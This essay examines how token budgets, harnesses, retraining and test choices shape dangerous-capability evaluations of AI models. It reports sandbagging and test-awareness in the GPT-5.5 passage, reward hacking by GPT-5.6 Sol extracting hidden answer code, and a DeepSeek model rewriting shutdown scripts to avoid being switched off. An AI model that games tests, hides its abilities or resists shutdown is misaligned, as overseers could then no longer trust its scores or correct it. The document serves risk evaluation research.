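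The invented model Heron completed 3 of 100 tasks in the unmodified app and 21 for a criminal with a copied jailbreak and a free harness. If an evaluator tested only the app, the gap for this criminal would be at least 18 tasks, and it could be larger if the criminal found a better free harness. The gap can also be negative. Heron completed 68 tasks for evaluators who had the filters switched off, and the criminal may have no way to match that score. A score is therefore a lower bound on what a particular attacker can do only if that attacker could use the same setup or a better one.

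Evaluators can't test every configuration, so they try a few good ones. Their results can also be too high, because the best score from 20 harnesses is partly luck. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR guards against this by choosing a harness on a small set of practice tasks and then running the model on a separate, larger set.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, retraining it or building a harness for it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become if something in ordinary use unlocks behavior that the tests did not. The second covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in tests.

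For the first purpose, a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the real attackers, and the evaluator compares the two groups' labor and skill. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The contractors could not outdo everyone who experiments with AI models, but they can read what those people publish. The comparison holds only while the model and the available methods stay the same, so the evaluator has to repeat the test as methods improve.

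A larger token budget may not reveal sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms can keep doing so when its budget rises from one million tokens to 100 million. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to training that removed its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these cases, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control cases. The result is therefore less reassuring, since the model might act differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

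### Early estimates of the gap

Even before AI agents became good at hacking, researchers had reason to expect large elicitation gaps. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They measured each improvement by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

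Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Asking a model to think step by step matched a more than ninefold increase on many benchmarks and required no training. Techniques that required training typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, amounts that many people who could not pay to train such a model could afford.

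The estimates are rough because they come from other researchers' published results. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic but not its chemistry. The estimates are also out of date, because current models already reason before answering and routinely use tools. Adding these gains to a 2026 score would count them twice.

### Bigger budgets in hacking tests

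The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how a larger token budget affects models' performance in hacking tests. The tests are 71 short tasks, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at 100 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models tested could finish The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could finish it.

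Later results from the same range show that more tokens don't always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average. In May 2026 AISI reported that this version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

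The short tasks gave a similar result. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reports that it and the security company Irregular each ran hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI says a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

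Few attackers would find the first of these steps expensive. An average run under the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive run cost less than $60. Running all 71 short tasks five times each at $10 a run would cost about $3,550. An evaluator who can't afford this for one model should at least say so, because many criminals could afford a single $10 run.

The token budget also affects how fast hacking ability seems to be growing. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A government that had decided to act once models could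 do a day's hacking work would act if the evaluator used the higher budget, but not if it used the lower one.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues also raised the budget on five tests outside cybersecurity, using six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last column of the table adjusts each gain for the size of the budget increase, assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

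| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
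| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget also rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is closer to FrontierMath's than to the health test's. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

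The setup was also generous in that models could submit up to 999 answers per run and, in half the runs, got automated feedback on whether each answer was right. The researchers counted a run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the misuse. A hacker can tell whether a password worked, so a test that reports success gives the model little information that a real attack wouldn't. Someone who asks a model how to make a poison can't safely test hundreds of answers. So the hacking results don't show that extra tokens would help as much with other dangerous tasks. AISI also expects the gains to be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

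Most evaluations still report one score at one level of spending (METR, 2026), which can also distort comparisons with people. In PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research, human experts scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as long (joelbkr, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*). The agent's shorter limit was perhaps reasonable when the test came out in April 2025, because the best models then stopped improving after a few hours. Evaluators who reuse that limit may cut newer models off while they are still making progress.

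### How much the harness matters

A large token budget helps little if the model loses its record of what it has already tried. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run into a shorter record. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges with compaction, and OpenAI points out that a harness without it would therefore understate what the model can do. AISI also used compaction in its large-budget tests, so those results reflect a better harness as well as more tokens.

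*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general office and research tasks. The first was ReAct, the simple loop of reasoning and acting that Gringras had used in safety tests. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. The third wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

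This 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. That matters less to an evaluator, who chooses the loop and the tools together, than to someone designing harnesses. Starace switched reasoning off for every model, so the gaps might differ at the settings people normally use.

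On the harder tasks, Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between harnesses, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5's scores on the same tasks differed by only 6 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a strong model will make up for a poor harness, or that one harness will suit every company's models.

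A better harness does not have to cost more. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the harder tasks with the harness that planned first, and that combination was also the cheapest in the study, at $0.23 per correct answer. The ReAct harness made the most tool calls and took the longest.

### The request for a Codex baseline

Developers also complain about settings that are too weak, which is why OpenAI asks evaluators for a baseline, or "common floor", in Codex, its own harness. It gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

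OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can also lead to restrictions. The request is therefore more believable as advice about measurement than a request for settings that lower scores would be.

The choice of harness might not change the results much, though. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its own harnesses with the two that developers sell, to answer skeptics who thought its general-purpose harnesses must be holding models back. It used its standard measure, the 50% time horizon. Human experts time themselves on software tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

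METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's version of ReAct. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and vote on them. It then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex was probably a little worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

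Token limits do not seem to explain this. Opus's time horizon in Claude Code barely changed when METR gave it 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. But METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for OpenAI's harness, and its adaptations of the two products were rough. METR doubts that the tuned version would have more than doubled the time horizon.

One reason the commercial harnesses did no better may be that their makers designed them for users who check in on the work, while METR's tasks have no user. In the runs, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. An attacker would have accepted that offer, so tests without a user may understate what the model can do with a competent attacker, whichever harness they use.

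The Codex baseline is still worth running, because if the evaluator's own harness outperforms it, OpenAI can't blame a low score on that harness. But the Codex result shouldn't be treated as the most an attacker could achieve.

### The dispute over o3's mathematics score

The best-known argument about elicitation concerned mathematics rather than hacking. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems on which other models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On April 18, 2025, after o3's public release, FrontierMath's creator, Epoch AI, reported a score of about 10% (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's o3*).

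OpenAI's December announcement included two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%, according to Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer. BusinessGhana notes that the lower score matched Epoch AI's result and that OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the higher one to aggressive use of computing power. But most coverage quoted only the 25%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more compute, and it tested o3 on 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The model had also changed. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the released o3 was better optimized for speed and real-world use than the demonstrated version, according to Candid.Technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, also found the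 released version significantly weaker than the December preview. With so many differences, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap came from the compute budget.

Both scores could be correct, because they measured different things. The 10% was a fair estimate of what a customer would get in April, while the 25% showed what OpenAI could do internally with an earlier version and far more computing power. Glazer, writing about o3-mini, which also had two very different scores, was "pretty sure" that the public could not reach the higher one. The same would have been true of an attacker with an ordinary account, so the gap for that attacker was much smaller than 15 points. The higher score would have been more useful for predicting what public models could do a year later.

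OpenAI's own FrontierMath score was harder to trust because the company had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but it gave outsiders good reason to want an independent test at the higher settings, which they never got.

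Epoch AI's own settings also changed. In November 2025 it raised its token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. In June 2026 it corrected or removed 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such errors probably lowered both companies' scores for o3, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the scores. For a newer set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI gives models web search and a command line, condenses long runs, and plans to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

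Following a developer's advice didn't always produce a clear result. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest problems, it limited response length as the developer, xAI, had recommended. xAI also paid for the test. The connection failed on 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. The reported score was 2%, or one problem. If Grok 4 had also solved those eight, the score would have been 19%.

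### Out-of-date tests in academic papers

Readers who rely on academic papers face a larger version of this problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. It used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

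Most of the papers did not say when the researchers ran the tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. This smaller figure is based on better data, but researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully. The typical gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

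The index measures how good the models were and doesn't account for how well the researchers used them, so the effect of weak settings would add to this gap. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a policymaker who reads that AI can't write working exploits may be reading about an old model tested with reasoning off.

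### Fair comparisons need shared settings

Someone who wants to know which of two models is better at hacking needs to test both under the same settings instead. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good use of shared settings. METR uses the same tasks, the same scoring and a small set of harnesses for every model, and it retested models when it moved to new testing software in early 2026.

Even a shared harness can favor one company's model. In Starace's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks by about 69% to 56% when both used ReAct. When both used the planner, actor and rater, Opus led by 84% to 75% if crashed runs are excluded. METR's preliminary results show a similar pattern, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

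Evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing two or three harnesses in advance, running every model in all of them, and reporting all the scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, because newer models often outperform older ones only when they have many tokens. The comparison would then show which model is better at each budget.

### When a success is not a success

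The lower-bound argument holds only if the successes are real. Reward hacking, or getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task, roughly doubled METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

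| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and its tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. Counting cheating as failure reduces the risk of exaggerating the model's ability. But it may understate that ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly.

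The distinction is harder to draw in a hacking test, because a model that breaks into the scoring software has still hacked a system, even though it hasn't done the assigned task. An evaluator should not count this as a success in the score but should still report what the model did. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so searching for a stronger harness could produce more false successes along with the real ones.

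### What a 5% success rate means to an attacker

Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network on 5% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $200. One success costs $200 / 0.05 = $4,000 on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

An attacker who stops after the first success would spend about $2,570 on average over those 20 tries, and at most $4,000. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker would need to budget for 59 tries, which could cost up to $11,800. A gang that expects a ransom of $100,000 would care more about the $4,000 than about the low success rate of 5%.

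The attempts may not be independent. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 5% success rate means the model always breaks into one network in 20 and never into the other 19, then trying the same network 20 times still gives only a 5% chance of getting in. The extra attempts then don't help a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, but a criminal who will rob anyone can try 20 different networks and have a 64% chance of getting into at least one. Evaluators should therefore report how often the model succeeded on each task as well as its average success rate.

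The cost of a success also depends on when the attacker gives up on an attempt. Hardly any attempts succeed on a very small budget per attempt, so each success is expensive, while a very large budget wastes money on attempts that went wrong early. AISI found that the cost per success fell and then rose again as the budget grew. A sensible attacker would stop near the budget where that cost is lowest, so an evaluator who calculates the cost only at the largest budget will make attacks look more expensive than they are.

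Real attackers face obstacles that these tests leave out. AISI's ranges simulate small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to them. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert the security staff, who could fix the weakness before the next attempt. The model's developer might also ban the attacker's account. A score on a range is a lower bound on what the model could do in that range, but a real company's network could be much harder to attack.

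### When a low score is reassuring

Someone who takes the lower-bound argument too far can dismiss every low score, since there is always another harness to try. No test could then show that a model is safe to release. Evaluators can't test every setup, but they can check whether the model still scores low with the ones that a particular attacker is likely to use.

Evaluators should first check whether the score is still rising with the budget. If it is, the test has not found the model's limit. If it has levelled off, the model may have reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long runs can also make the score level off. Rerunning the test in a different kind of harness would help distinguish these causes, as would having a skilled person work through a few of the failed tasks with the model interactively.

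Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of finishing The Last Ones, even with up to 100 million tokens and a harness that condensed earlier work. This is decent evidence that an amateur with the same model and less money would not have finished the range by leaving the model to work alone. It is weaker evidence about a government's hackers, who could build better tools and do the hardest steps themselves.

A reassuring test result also becomes less reliable over time, even if the model never changes, because tokens get cheaper and people publish better harnesses. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. The size of the buffer should depend on how long the model will stay available and whether the developer can still restrict it after release.

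## Open-weight models, where the attacker chooses every setting

OpenAI and Google can stop customers from changing the temperature on some of their newest models because they control the software that runs those models. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control when it publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own or rented computers and choose the temperature, system prompt, harness and token budget. The developer can still recommend settings, but it can't see whether anyone uses them, and there are no user accounts for it to ban.

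Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the developer's filters and monitors, which run on the developer's servers. They can also remove the model's trained refusals by training it further or editing its weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that assessors of open-weight models should test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them.

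An attacker may still start from the recommended settings, because they often make a model work better. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai supplies (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). An evaluator studying misuse should treat the developer's recommended settings as a starting point and then look for stronger ones.

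### OpenAI retrains its own model for harm

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can remove the refusals.

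Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the finished one much further. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods and ran the larger gpt-oss model at its highest reasoning effort.

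OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises, to see whether either would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

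The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version exceeded the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released version would have given an accurate score for people who use the model unmodified, but would have badly underestimated what someone could get by retraining it. However, the retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

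Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

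The hacking training hardly helped, raising scores on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error and leaving them below o3's. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for weaknesses could perhaps make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live network.

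OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version had reached High, and the company released the model.

The biology evidence is good for its time, because the researchers worked hard at the kind of improvement an outsider would find most expensive. The hacking evidence is weaker. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the five simulated networks without hints, so the test could not measure how far any of them was from succeeding. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the harness was also basic. AISI later found that harder simulated networks needed tens of millions of tokens, and a better harness might have improved gpt-oss's results more than the retraining did.

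### Why outsiders reviewed the work and did not repeat it

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method. Over several weeks, it shared records of the test runs and details of the training with them, and they recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some, which changed the final training process, and published its reasons for rejecting others. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), independent tests would have been less useful because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large training runs.

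That is a fair description of most non-profits. But reviewers who can't train the model themselves can only spot steps that look weak, and can't discover that a different approach would have produced a much higher score.

When OpenAI asked evaluators for a Codex baseline, it risked higher scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. With the open-weight model, a low score cleared the way for a release that the company wanted, which is when an independent attempt is most valuable. Since the release, any government with a few million dollars has been able to make one without OpenAI's permission or help.

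### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that the best US model solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

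Critics objected to CAISI's cost comparison, which used API prices and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. An article on CryptoRank complained that the report didn't mention that people can install DeepSeek's models on their own machines, and that it left out newer versions for which DeepSeek had cut its API prices by more than half.

The point about newer versions is reasonable for a customer comparing prices, but it is much weaker against the jailbreak result. Amazon could hope that its customers would move to the latest Rekognition, but an attacker who prefers R1-0528 can keep a copy indefinitely because its weights are open, so the model version is also a setting the attacker chooses.

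#### V4 Pro at DeepSeek's recommended settings

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, published in May 2026, covered V4 Pro. CAISI downloaded the weights, hosted the model itself, and used the developer's recommended temperature, system prompt, response length and maximum reasoning. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check its setup. These steps make it hard for DeepSeek to argue that CAISI misconfigured the model.

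CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's technical report had put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the disagreement. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%), but it scored well below it on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language (44% against 60%), and on a set of difficult hacking exercises (an estimated 32% against 46%). CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results.

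DeepSeek could still object to the harness and the budget, which were CAISI's own. CAISI used a standard ReAct agent and allowed one million "weighted" tokens for each hacking exercise. Its report on Z.ai's model explains the weighting:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The total input is large because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose a run writes 300,000 tokens, reads a million different ones, and takes in 20 million altogether, counting everything it rereads. It uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just within the limit. The limit is therefore more generous than it sounds, and comparing it with AISI's budgets requires converting one into the other.

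CAISI says its scores on one public programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and budget. This has little effect on the eight-month figure, because every model ran under the same budget rules and in the same kind of harness, though the harness may have suited some models better than others. But it is a strong reason not to treat the 32% as the most an attacker could get out of V4 Pro.

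#### Whether the safeguard comparison is fair

In the Z.ai report, CAISI tested the safeguards of closed US models with the filters the public gets. It tested the Chinese open-weight models without any added filters, as they would run if someone hosted them privately. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards.

This setup is useful for warning a company that plans to host one of these models, since the company will get no filters unless it adds them. But it doesn't show which developer is better at training a model to refuse, because some of the models were tested with filters and others without. It also doesn't show what a user of DeepSeek's own app would get.

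CAISI also stopped short of what an attacker could do. It did not test versions with their trained refusals removed, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound. The 94% for R1-0528 is therefore not a worst case, though it could rise by at most six points.

In early December 2026, V4 Pro was still the newest DeepSeek model in NIST's list of evaluations. DeepSeek had released an updated version in August and paid Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, to test it. Concordia AI designed and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise that these shutdown cases were tests, so neither figure is a reliable guide to ordinary use.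 Guardrails also raised its resistance to jailbreaks by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk.

DeepSeek has since accepted the main principle behind CAISI's setup. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that, under a policy DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026, approval for its app and API no longer covers release of the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) adds that every model DeepSeek intends to release openly must be tested without the filters that protect its online service. DeepSeek therefore has little ground to object when an outside evaluator also leaves the filters off. But removing the filters only reproduces what a downloader starts with, and the gpt-oss study shows how much a capable downloader can change afterwards.

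### Three kinds of attacker

"The attacker" in these tests might be any of several quite different people.

| Attacker | What they can change | A test that resembles them | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice with a chat app | The wording of requests, and which app or ready-made model they use | A trial in which novices do the task with and without AI | Better tools that other people publish later |
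| A skilled user with a custom harness | Also the system prompt, temperature, tools, budget and number of attempts | A strong harness and a large budget, using a copy without refusals | Abilities that only further training would add |
| A funded group that can retrain the model | Also the weights | A study like OpenAI's | Groups with better methods or more money |

With a closed model, novices benefit little from what more skilled misusers build. A novice who uses ChatGPT, for example, gets nothing from a criminal group's private harness. With open weights, one person can do the difficult work and publish the modified model for everybody. Wallace and colleagues list several "uncensored" models that people had already released, some of them derived from DeepSeek's R1. A novice who wants a model without refusals can download one of these instead of learning how to remove the refusals.

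The person who improves an open model may not mean any harm. Suppose a biotechnology start-up spends $2 million training an open model to solve laboratory problems, then publishes it so that other scientists can use it. A novice could then download the improved model without having to fund the training. Wallace and colleagues make the similar point that dangerous skill could be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work.

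OpenAI's High level in biology is about helping novices, and no novice has a training budget of several million dollars. But a novice could use a model that someone else paid to train, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's assumed attacker was unrealistically rich. Also, most of the gain in the biology tests came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so a skilled user with a published refusal-free copy and a decent search tool might get much of that gain for far less money.

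### What happens when novices try

A more serious objection is that maximal elicitation measures what a model can write, but a dangerous person still has to act on what it writes. Two randomised trials published in 2026 tested this with novices, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

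In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

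The laboratory result is the best evidence that written tests overstate the danger from novices. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but the novice still has to avoid contaminating them. No choice of temperature, harness or budget would have corrected for this, because a written task doesn't test laboratory skill. Even from a model's best written answers, an evaluator learns much more about the model than about whether a particular amateur would succeed.

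But nine successes among 153 people are too few to show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues later estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and did not measure AI's effect on people who already have laboratory training.

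The computer-based trial does support the complaint about settings. The models often scored higher working alone than the novices did working with them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. A test with maximal elicitation would have overstated what these novices could achieve at the time. I expect that gap to shrink as products get better at asking the right questions and doing the work themselves, because novices will then need less skill to use them well.

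Tests that simulate a strong attacker show whether the model can do a dangerous task, and trials with novices show how many people could make use of that ability. An evaluator needs to know both. If a retrained model in a good harness can't do the task, novice trials are probably unnecessary. If it can, calling the model dangerous in the hands of "anyone" before running a novice trial goes beyond the evidence.

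### Does only the added risk count?

Another objection accepts the strong attacker but asks what the release changes. If an equally capable model is already available to download, publishing one more gives the attacker almost nothing. The quantity that matters is then the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Wallace and colleagues gave a lot of weight to the comparison with existing open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers had retrained gpt-oss as best they could, but had not retrained the rival models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen 3). This unfair comparison strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little, because retrained rivals would presumably have scored higher and made the addition look even smaller.

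The comparison with o3 is less useful for this purpose. An attacker can't download o3, and the version in the biology tests had no refusals, unlike the one the public could use. The fact that gpt-oss scored below o3 is evidence that it was below High, but not that attackers already had a model as good.

The argument also has a flaw when many developers use it one after another. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100 on some scale, and the best open model scores 80. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring four points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that it added very little, but the fifth model scores 100. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

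The baseline moves quickly. On CAISI's hacking exercises, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% in spring 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 39%. A model that scored 38% would have been ahead of V4 Pro in May but behind GLM-5.2 in July.

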